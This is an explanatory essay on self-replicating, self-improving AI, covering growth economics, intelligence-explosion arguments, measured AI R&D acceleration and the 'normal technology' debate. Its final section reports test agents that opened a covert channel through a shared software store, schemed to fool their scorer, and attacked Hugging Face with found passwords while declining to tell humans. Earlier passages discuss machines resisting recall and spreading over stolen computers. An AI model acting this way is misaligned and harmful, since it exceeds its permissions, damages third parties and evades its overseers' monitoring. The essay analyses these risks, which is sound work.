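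The paper is a preliminary draft. For part of the data, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines took over in each year, a step they call "heroic". Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about growth to weak links. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, mainly because he or she expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

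The two sides agree about more than these forecasts suggest. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if machines do every task, output is proportional to capital (an "AK economy"), and growth explodes because the machines keep improving. If people must always do 5 per cent of tasks, the economy eventually grows only as fast as people get better at those tasks. The bottleneck argument is therefore compatible with the claim that a machine able to do everything would transform the economy, but it is a reason to doubt that a machine able to do nearly everything would have nearly the same effect.

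It also matters which tasks are left to humans. Jones and Tonetti suggest that these could include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, and playing professional sport. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Professional sport seems supplementary, since a shortage of footballers wouldn't stop anyone from building a power station, as a shortage of electricians would. A machine could multiply quickly even if humans still did many jobs, provided that none of those jobs was needed to make more machines.

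### Energy, land and customers

Even if machines could do every task, they would still take up space and use electricity. Korinek and Suh expect chips and chip factories to be short-term bottlenecks, because people or machines can build more of them. But investment can't produce more land, minerals or sunlight.

Suppose these fixed resources have a share of 0.1 in production, just as capital had a share of 0.3 in the first equation. Doubling the machines then raises output by 87 per cent instead of 100. With the same saving and wear as before, growth slows and eventually stops, but only after output has grown about two-million-fold. If the share is 0.3, growth stops after output has grown about 43-fold. The result depends heavily on the share, and nobody knows what the share would be in an economy run by machines.

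This equation also assumes, in the machines' favor, that more of them can make up for almost any shortage of minerals or power. If each machine instead needs a fixed amount of electricity, running ten times as many machines takes ten times the electricity. Even before their number reached any final limit, its growth would have to wait for someone to build more power stations.

Fixed resources also hurt wages. When Korinek and Suh add them to a scenario in which there are always some tasks only people can do, wages peak after about ten years. After about 25 years, a worker's labor is worth no more than a machine's. Investment slows because there isn't enough land or ore to make more machines useful, while automation continues.

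The remaining limit is whether customers have money to spend. Exley argues that well-paid office workers keep restaurants, builders and taxi drivers in business, so if the office workers lose their incomes, everyone else soon will too. The growth models mostly avoid this problem by assumption. Real families mostly live on their wages and own few machines, but Korinek and Suh model a single representative household that does the work and owns all the machines, so it still has plenty to spend when wages collapse.

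Spending on new machines could replace some of the lost demand. In the example with 40 per cent growth, half of all output goes to investment. But investors want to sell something eventually, and they may stop building if they can't see who will buy it. Governments could tax the owners and pay everyone else, and JVI's slides recommend using part of the extra output this way. Exley says the arithmetic of such payments is impossible. That is hard to believe of an economy that doubles every two years, but it may be true of one where the layoffs come long before the growth.

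### Copies made to order

These calculations don't require a machine to escape from anyone. A company could rent the chips and start 2.5 million instances of its model, and the effect on wages would be the same even though this is copying rather than self-replication. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, letting AI help produce more AI doesn't change the ratio between the wages of workers it can replace and those it can't.

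Copying files is not enough to reach the 40 per cent growth rate. Mines, chip factories and power stations would also have to expand without waiting for human workers, so the machines would need something close to closure. If people still had to do a tenth of the work of building machines, the number of machines would be limited by the tenfold ceiling too. People could still own all the machines and facilities and approve every order. If a board of directors voted each year to build 40 per cent more machines, their number would grow as fast as if they multiplied at that rate unasked, but the board could stop the growth by voting no.

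## Machines that design better machines

If a board votes every year for more machines of the same design, the newest will be no better at its job than the first. Improving a machine is different from making more copies of it, and until recently people did nearly all the work of improving machines such as looms.

Technology has always helped to improve technology to some extent. Machine tools cut the parts for better machine tools, and engineers use computers to design computer chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that if this counts as self-improvement, the term could apply to almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. But people did most of the designing, so progress was limited by how fast they could think of ideas and try them out. A machine that designed its own successor would remove that limit, so many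 people consider design, rather than reproduction, the real break with earlier technology. Von Neumann showed that a machine can build something more complicated than itself, but in his scheme the plans for the added parts had to come from outside or from a lucky copying mistake.

### The last invention

I. J. Good made the classic argument in an article usually dated 1965. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that outdoes "any man however clever" at every kind of mental work. Such a machine would also be better than people at designing machines, so it could design one better than itself. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which would make the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". In the same sentence, as reprinted in Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, he added the condition that the machine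 be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good (1966) opens *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by declaring that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

His first step is stronger than it looks. The first machine that designs better than any human would itself be designed by people. Given the same problem and the same equipment, it should do at least as well as they did, and probably somewhat better. This is a reply to the objection that such a machine might still be unable to design anything better than itself.

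Good's argument has a gap because it compares the machine with "any man", while companies build leading AI systems. A machine that surpasses every individual engineer might still be a worse designer than a company's engineers working together. Copying strengthens Good's argument, since a machine that outdoes the best engineer can run as a thousand copies.

Good's "unquestionably" is much harder to defend, because each machine could design a better one without any explosion. If the first redesign adds 10 per cent to the machine's ability, the second 5 per cent, the third 2.5 per cent and so on, the machines keep improving forever, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues make the same criticism of Good. The explosion may not follow if ideas get harder to find, or if something other than intelligence slows the research.

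### Chalmers's three premises

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, restated the argument as premises and a conclusion, so that a reader who disagrees can say where:

1. There will soon be AI, meaning a machine about as intelligent as a human.
2. Soon after that there will be AI+, a machine more intelligent than humans.
3. Soon after that there will be AI++, a machine far more intelligent than humans.

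Therefore there will be AI++. Each line holds only "absent defeaters", meaning unless something such as a war or a ban prevents it.

Prinz (2013) summarises the reasons for the first two premises. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that the method that produces AI will be "extendible", meaning that people can improve it to produce more intelligent systems. The third premise applies the same reasoning to the machines' own design work, with each generation better at designing the next.

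Some ways of making an intelligent being are not extendible, meaning that improving the method doesn't produce more intelligent beings. The New Atlantis, reporting on a talk by Chalmers, notes that this is true of both biological reproduction and brain emulation. Parents who became more efficient at having children would have more children, not cleverer ones, and a more accurate copy of a brain is only closer to the original. Similarly, ten million copies of a machine may get a great deal done, but replication alone doesn't lead from AI+ to AI++.

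The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and complained, in an article carried by IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. This objection can be answered because the argument's steps depend on just one ability, designing AI. If AI+ means "better than people at designing AI", engineers can compare its designs with people's. This definition weakens the conclusion, though. AI++ would be a superb designer of AI systems, but it would take a separate argument to show that it was also good at medicine or war.

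### Whether the gains shrink or grow

Good and Chalmers both need the gains not to shrink. Economists have a simple formula for this, which Cunningham and colleagues take from a 1995 model of innovation by Charles Jones:

rate of improvement = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

- A is the level of ability reached so far. (Strictly, Cunningham and colleagues use it for the efficiency of the training methods, which in turn raises ability.)
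- L is the amount of research effort.
- λ (lambda) is the return on added research effort. If it is 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress. It is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. If machines do all of it, and their research effort rises in proportion to their ability, A takes the place of L:

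rate of improvement = A^(1 + λ − β)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, A^(λ − β). Each doubling of ability multiplies this rate by 2^λ, because the researchers are better, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Growth speeds up without limit only if λ is larger than β.

If λ = 1, β = 0.5 and ability initially grows at 10 per cent a year, the first doubling takes 5.9 years, the second 4.1 and the third 2.9. The formula gives infinite ability after 20 years. No real machine can be infinitely able, so progress would presumably keep accelerating until something the formula leaves out, such as the electricity supply, stopped it.

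With λ = 0.5, β = 1 and the same start, the first doubling takes 8.3 years, the second 11.7 and the third 16.6. The machines keep improving themselves forever without human help, but after a century they are only 36 times as able as at the start. Steady growth at the original rate would have made them more than 10,000 times as able. Self-improvement can therefore produce either an explosion in ability or a growth rate that keeps falling.

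In industries from farming to semiconductors, companies have needed more and more research effort to keep progress steady. This shows that ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't settle which case applies to AI, because in those industries the products weren't doing the research.

The two numbers can also change. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on chips. If it already runs at half the maximum possible speed, improvements can at most double its speed. They think AI progress may come in "growth spurts", in which machines quickly use up the gains available in one part of the work, and further gains then depend on progress in another. They also think machines are more likely to speed up first in tasks whose answers are easy to check, including much of AI research, than in messier work. This again fits the weaker conclusion, since AI systems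 could become extraordinarily good at improving training methods without becoming much better at running a hospital.

Replication can also speed up progress. A company with a better model earns more, buys more chips and runs more copies, which do more research. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to the design loop and find that progress can accelerate if the two together are strong enough, even when the design loop alone is too weak. But they expect the economic loop to be slower because chip factories take years to build.

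### Thorstad's doubt about growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that the claim rests on "undersupported growth assumptions" and that the leading philosophical defences of it fail.

In terms of the formula, the claim requires λ to stay greater than β through many rounds of redesign. A few successful rounds would not establish that, just as a child's growth between two and twelve is no reason to expect a four-metre adult. Thorstad is surely right that people who make this claim should provide evidence for it.

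The best reply is that a lack of support for fast growth isn't evidence of slow growth. The strength of the feedback is unknown, but researchers can try to measure it. The claim Thorstad disputes is also very ambitious. If self-improvement stopped at twice the ability of the best human scientist, he would have been right about the singularity, but the world would still contain a machine smarter than humans.

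### Chollet and the surroundings of intelligence

In a 2017 essay, François Chollet argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible. His own summary, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, is that a brain is one piece of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". He holds that most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in civilisation. On this view, a machine that redesigned its own "brain" would be improving a part that wasn't limiting it. According to Mind Matters (2018), Chollet expects human intelligence to keep rising with civilisation and AI, but at a linear pace.

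The computer scientist Scott Aaronson found Chollet's essay annoying. Chollet argues that extremely intelligent people don't achieve correspondingly extraordinary things, and Aaronson offers von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples. Chollet also argues that machines won't recursively improve themselves because humans don't. This argument is weak, because people can't rearrange their own neurons to test a different design, while engineers change the design of AI models all the time.

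Chollet's central point still holds despite these replies. Newton would have achieved little if he had grown up alone on an island. But a new AI model has already learned from much of what civilisation has written down, and it can use existing laboratories and work with copies of itself. Even if intelligence belongs to civilisations, we can ask whether a civilisation with millions of fast machine researchers would improve faster than one without them. The answer again depends on λ and β, so Chollet has moved the question to a larger system without answering it.

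Chollet's prediction of linear progress is hard to test because the result depends on the scale. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues treat each extra point on it as multiplying ability by the same factor, about 2.7. A straight line on the index would then mean exponential growth in ability, so the same data could support Chollet's prediction if progress is measured in index points and contradict it if progress is measured in ability.

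### Engineering without judgement

By 2026, AI systems were doing a good deal of AI research. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported Anthropic's September announcement that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. That figure was for August, and Anthropic's own post on the pace of AI development put the February figure below 1 per cent. People still supervised this work. The figure needs an outside check because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

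It also measures who does the work rather than how fast the work goes. If Claude did a quarter of the research instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research as a whole would go only a third faster. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company had said AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast.

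In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on research that has no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data a model sees have changed since its training. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful chips. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results.

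The agents did all the engineering. They debugged their computing set-up, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, much like the human researchers', but abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Automated reviewers repeatedly told the agents that the papers weren't good enough, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

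This looks like a lack of judgement rather than of technical skill, and a trial with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same result. The results cover only two questions, though. The graders also knew that a machine had written the papers, and may have favoured their own approach. Two members of the team, Kapoor and Narayanan, wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. The team published the graders' reviews so that others can judge for themselves. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much of the progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research. If most of it comes from trying thousands of variations and keeping whatever scores best, agents like these may already be useful enough to speed it up a lot.

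### Fifteen per cent a point

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out in September whether the feedback was strong enough to sustain itself. Their calculation has three steps:

1. Making training methods about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points to a model's score on Epoch's index.
2. In the past, efficiency has risen about as fast as research effort, since both have roughly tripled each year.
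3. To keep up the pace without more people or chips, those 6.5 points therefore have to make research about 2.7 times as productive, which is roughly 15 per cent for each point.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Claude models 16 points apart. When the weaker one came out in February 2025, it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that a recent model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, but the researchers think the staff were probably exaggerating. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration", though the loops seem to be strengthening.

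The calculation is useful mainly for identifying what to measure. Its figures are very rough, as its makers admit, and an average over a year and a half could hide a much higher return from the newest models.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, published the best outside evidence so far. Its researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on its version of Epoch's index (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and saw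 no sign of a serious bottleneck in the coming year.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR also warned that tests with easily checked answers may exaggerate the gains and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

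Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but removing the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

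The acceleration may have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that progress had sped up on three of four measures and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. So a good idea can speed up the whole industry without machines having done the research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR concluded that breakthroughs, new data and hiring might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted.

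Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, meaning that AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

The pace of progress could double in the first year of either case in the formula. When a company suddenly gets a lot of extra research effort from its machines, progress speeds up at once, even if β is larger than λ. The pace then falls back in the fizzling case, as the easy ideas run out, and keeps rising in the explosive case. One year of data from a company that was also adding chips can't show which case applies. METR's result is still evidence against the view that AI would be no real help with AI research, and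 against a confident reading of the 9 per cent.

Machines also don't yet do the job Good described. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely by itself. Anthropic's researchers mostly use it as an assistant.

### A fixed design would be enough

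A self-replicating machine smarter than humans doesn't have to result from an intelligence explosion or start one. People might build it gradually, with ordinary tools and a lot of help from earlier models. If they succeeded and all progress in AI design then stopped for good, the machine would still be better than the best people at the tasks that matter, and it could still make working copies of itself that do the same. It would therefore satisfy the first four premises. So refuting Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow wouldn't make the machine any less possible.

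An intelligence explosion doesn't require self-replication. A model could design its successor on a company's computers while employees ordered and installed the chips and approved each new version. The designs would improve faster and faster, even though the machines still depended on people to reproduce.

An intelligence explosion would leave people less time to respond to advances in AI. If AI systems take twenty years to go from slightly better than people to far better, governments can pass laws and engineers can study the early models' mistakes. Over six months, the next model may arrive while they are still debating the previous one.

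A fixed design would also be easier to resist. All its copies would share the same weaknesses, so a trick that worked against one would probably work against the rest, and people could keep improving their defences. The copies could still learn from experience and pass on their notes, as the small models in Anthropic's experiments did, but they couldn't redesign whatever made them easy to fool.

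## Whether the difference is one of kind or of degree

People can stop a loom by switching it off, so they have never needed defences against one. Whether a self-replicating machine smarter than humans would differ from ordinary automation in kind or only in degree depends largely on whether simple remedies like this would still work.

Every new technology differs from older ones in some way. Electricity can travel along a wire and steam power can't, but that was no reason to think people would lose control of electricity. A test for a difference in kind should therefore look for something people could always do with earlier machines but could no longer do with a self-replicating machine smarter than humans. If they could still do it with more effort, the difference is one of degree.

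### Four tests

1. Who decides how many there are?
2. Do people have to keep them going, for instance with parts and repairs?
3. Can people recall them, meaning take every one of them out of use, as a carmaker does with a model whose brakes fail?
4. Can they take up work that nobody designed them for?

The table applies these questions to a loom, the full scenario, and two cases that each have only one of the machine's properties. One is the rabbits descended from about two dozen that a landowner released in Victoria in 1859 so he could hunt them. The other is an imaginary superhuman system that runs on hardware only people can build and operate.

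| | Who decides how many? | Do people keep them going? | Can people recall them? | Can they take up new work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loom | The mill owner | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rabbits in Australia | Nobody. They breed until food, disease or people stop them | No | No, though people have tried | No |
| Superhuman system on human-run hardware | The people who supply the hardware | Yes | Yes, if they are willing to | Yes |
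| Full scenario | The machines, within the limits of energy and materials | No | Only if people can defeat them | Yes |

### What each property adds

The rabbits spread over most of Australia despite fences and poison, without having to outwit people. In 1950 scientists released myxomatosis, a viral disease that killed most of the rabbits it infected. The survivors bred, later generations resisted the disease better, and numbers partly recovered. But many rabbits had to die first, because they couldn't study the virus or warn each other about it.

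A superhuman system that couldn't reproduce could still do almost any job for people, and its owners could order enough copies to transform wages. People could stop it, but they might not want to. Society might come to depend on it as heavily as it depends on electricity, which nobody would shut off today because hospitals and water pumps need it. But being unwilling to stop something is different from being unable to. Australians wanted to get rid of their rabbits and couldn't, because the rabbits kept breeding.

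A self-replicating machine smarter than humans could work on whatever limited its numbers, whereas a simpler replicator might stay contained until someone made a mistake. If a shortage of chips or a new security program stopped the smarter machine, it could look for a way around the obstacle and send the solution to all its copies. A superhuman system running on hardware that people control might find the same solution, but it would still have to ask them for more computers. The self-replicating machines could also anticipate an attempt to recall them and prepare to resist it.

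Some machines would fall between ordinary automation and full independence from people. An AI agent that spread over stolen computers would control how many copies of itself it made, but it would still need people to run the power stations. A self-replicating factory might need anywhere from three technicians to a thousand. These cases suggest that the difference is one of degree, but a small difference of degree can produce opposite results. Suppose there are 1,000 copies of a program, and each makes 0.9 new copies on average before someone removes it. After 50 rounds, about five copies are left. If the defenders are slightly slower to remove them, so that each makes 1.1 new copies instead, there are about 117,000.

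### Dynamos and driverless cars

General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, are used across the whole economy and prompt further inventions. People who think AI is continuous with the past naturally compare it to these technologies, which changed nearly everything while people stayed in charge of them. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, so they can call AI normal and still expect it to change a great deal. They mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and that its effects will arrive over decades.

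"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will take decades to transform the economy. After an AI method is invented, someone has to turn it into products, and then people have to change how they work. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from it until they rearranged their factories around production lines. Similarly, one study found that 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

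Adoption is even slower where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

The essay also treats the ability to take up new work as a matter of degree. It describes computing as a ladder, where each rung reduces the effort programmers need to make a computer do a new task. Language models have made it fairly easy to build a translation program, for example. But Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the effort will fall as easily for important tasks that nobody can simulate. AlphaZero learned to play games by playing against itself for a few hours, while self-driving cars took more than twenty years because developers couldn't safely let them learn that fast on real roads.

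They expect a growing share of human work to be directing and supervising AI systems. They think companies will mostly want this supervision, since badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Their example is the self-driving company Cruise, which took more risks than its rival Waymo and fell behind partly because it lost its licence.

The essay only briefly mentions an agent that escapes and copies itself. Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a case of misalignment, in which an AI acts against the intentions of its developer or user. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. For example, astronomers once gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and better measurements later settled the question.

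The essay's evidence about adoption is good, but it comes from technologies that spread only when people choose to use them. The rabbits spread without farmers having to adopt them. A self-replicating machine that earned its money honestly would need customers and would grow no faster than they changed their habits, but one that ran on stolen computers could grow without customers. The essay's case for slow change is therefore strong for the AI that companies sell, and much weaker for the machine in the scenario.

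### The most careless users

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (Scott Alexander and co-authors, AI Futures Project, 2025) replies that the most aggressive users, rather than the most cautious, determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis program, but one study found that 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. Another found that AI use among legal professionals had risen from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Often people started typing questions into a chatbot without any institution deciding that they should, which they could never have done with the older prediction programs.

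Like the 40 per cent figure, these surveys don't show how much people rely on AI. But the AI Futures Project has a better argument, which is that its forecast depends on only a few users. AI companies are skilled users and face little regulation. If they use their own models to do AI research, progress could speed up enormously before the average hospital has trained its staff to use AI.

The reply also disputes that the slow progress of self-driving cars reveals a natural limit. Human teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. The cars took longer because they learn less from each hour of experience, and there is no obvious reason why machines must always be worse than teenagers at learning from experience.

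Alexander and his co-authors agree that progress will be continuous, with no single moment at which everything changes. But they point out that Mount Everest is continuous too, and you still wouldn't want to ski down it. This is a fair answer to anyone who infers from continuous change that people will have time to adapt, though it doesn't show how fast the change will be.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor more about speed than about anything else. The essay accepts that they may well be right that work will still look familiar in 2035, but argues that adoption is slow because of how institutions work, and that a slow change can still be unlike any before it. It also questions the comparison with electricity. Most predictions of a break with the past were wrong, but if that meant every new thing must resemble earlier ones,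 nothing could ever be a greater change than its predecessors.

That is a good objection to treating the past as proof, but the past is still evidence. Someone who doubted every predicted revolution in technology would usually have been right. According to the essay, earlier technologies helped people think, while AI can do the thinking. This difference is relevant to the table's question about new work but not to the other three, because a thinking machine whose owners build every copy and can switch them all off still belongs in the third row.

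oliviahelens also objects to the idea that the risk is speculative. The asteroid was on one path, and astronomers needed only to measure it. The risk from AI depends on billions of future decisions by people who deploy it, some of them malicious, so it is more like the risk of nuclear war. This seems right about misuse. It seems less right about whether a given kind of AI system will disobey its instructions, which researchers can investigate by testing it.

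### Narayanan and Kapoor's answers

Narayanan and Kapoor said from the start that they were stating a worldview and would not rebut every argument for superintelligence. They have since debated members of the AI Futures Project. In September 2025 they published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they said they had renamed their newsletter after the essay, had written two follow-ups and were turning the framework into a book. They have kept their main thesis and still describe AI in their newsletter as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence".

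They helped run the Kirgis experiment on AI agents' research judgement, which is probably their best answer to the claim that AI companies will soon automate their own research. However, METR's later findings at Anthropic count against that answer.

The original essay also limits its claims in a way that both sides tend to overlook. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome over the coming decades. They don't claim that progress will stop there, and they say they don't know what comes next. They also exclude military AI. So someone could accept nearly all of their forecast and still think that a machine in the bottom row of the table would be a new kind of thing, if anyone ever built it.

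The disagreement matters now because the two views lead to opposite policies. If AI is a normal technology, the main danger is that a few companies or governments will gain too much power, and sharing the technology widely helps prevent that. If a system might one day resist being recalled, sharing it widely increases the danger, because nobody can take back weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this conflict and doubt that a compromise would work.

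### Whether the machine needs aims of its own

A population that grows without permission can do great damage just by using things that people need. Rabbits ruined Australian farmers this way, by eating the grass. So a machine could do harm even if, as sceptics often say, it has no desires and therefore no reason to harm anyone. It could also cause harm while pursuing an aim that a person gave it, whether that person was malicious or only careless in describing the task.

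The best-known argument for catastrophe relies on the machine's aims. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) breaks it into two premises. The "singularity claim" is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point humans lose control of it. The "orthogonality thesis" is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a superintelligent machine might have no goal except making paperclips.

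Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. The singularity claim requires general intelligence, the broad kind that people have, which includes the ability to think about whether a goal is worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis requires only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving any given goal. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow, just as "banks are beside rivers" and "my money is in a bank" don't imply that my money is beside a river.

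If "intelligence" has the same meaning throughout the argument, one premise or the other becomes doubtful. A machine with general intelligence could question why it was making paperclips, and might stop. If the machine had only instrumental intelligence, it would never question its goal, but it would then lack an ability that people have, so it is less clear that people would lose control of it.

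Switching between the two meanings of "intelligence" is a serious problem for the argument, but one way to repair it is to use the instrumental meaning in both premises. Humans might lose control of a machine that was better than they were at planning, persuasion and computer security, even if it never reflected on its goals. A defender of the argument would have to show that those skills are enough for this to happen. That claim is about what the machine could do, and it doesn't depend on how "intelligence" is defined.

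The other repair is to point out that an agent can question a goal without giving it up. Many people can explain why their job does harm and still go to work. A Kantian would reply that these people aren't being fully rational. That may be true, but if superhuman machines weren't fully rational either, they too could keep pursuing a harmful goal after questioning it.

### The second species

The AI researcher Richard Ngo avoids some of these difficulties in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). He calls his version the "second species" argument, because it concludes that humans could become only the second most powerful species on Earth. It has four steps:

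1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with what people want.
4. As a result, the AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide about forests, even though hardly anyone wishes gorillas harm. The argument from this comparison relies only on the observation that whatever people have more of has given them power over other animals, so it doesn't require an exact definition of intelligence.

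Much of Ngo's argument depends on its second step. A system can answer very hard questions without pursuing large-scale goals, and a company might prefer to sell it that way. The third step isn't automatic either, since people choose how to train the machines and can examine them, whereas gorillas had no influence on how humans turned out.

The word "species" also suggests reproduction, which none of the four steps mentions. A species that depends on another to breed it is closer to livestock. As long as humans run the power stations and chip factories, a superhuman AI seeking control would have to persuade them, deceive them or make itself too useful to switch off. It might succeed, as Butler's machines do by being profitable. But until it could look after its own hardware, it would be in a weaker position than people are among gorillas, because people never depended on gorillas for food.

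The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* argues that even the AI Narayanan and Kapoor expect would amount to a new intelligent form of life, the first that humans have dealt with since the Neanderthals. Its author thinks such systems would be conscious and should have legal rights. If that is correct, the difference from looms would be momentous. But a population can be hard to recall whether or not its members are conscious. People have trouble getting rid of rabbits, which are presumably conscious, and of bacteria, which presumably aren't.

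### The attack on Hugging Face

The arguments about aims used to rest almost entirely on imagined machines. In July 2026, a large group of real AI agents did something nobody had asked them to do. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

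OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a security test. Each agent had to break into a target program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. This was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the targets, though the test's makers hadn't intended that. The agents ran in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), but they could all install software from the same internal store. One agent with an impossible task found that it could create folders in the store and that other agents could read the folders' names, so it used a name to ask for help.

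Within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages this way, and eventually about 1,200 were. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. OpenAI's version of the automatic scorer didn't check how they had got the flag, so they could have passed by handing it in on the first night. But they believed the scorer would read the records of their work and reject a flag they had obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. On 10 July one of them found working passwords for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents joined the attack on the company, hoping to find information about the scorer there.

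The agents knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and continued. A handful considered telling a human, but none did. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, another vetoed the idea as improper, and the first dropped it. The agents could evidently recognise an ethical objection, but they usually went ahead anyway. This somewhat supports the second reply to Müller and Cannon, though agents that overlook the easy solution to their own task are far from superintelligent.

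The incident also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that agents trained to maximise a single score over a long period would, in open-ended real situations, be more ineffective than dangerous. These agents pursued a score for days and were both ineffective and dangerous. They never found a general way to fool the scorer, and they got deep into another company's computers while trying. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect unreliable systems to fail in less important settings before anyone trusts them with serious ones. That did happen here, as the agents were only taking a test, but they still did damage during it.

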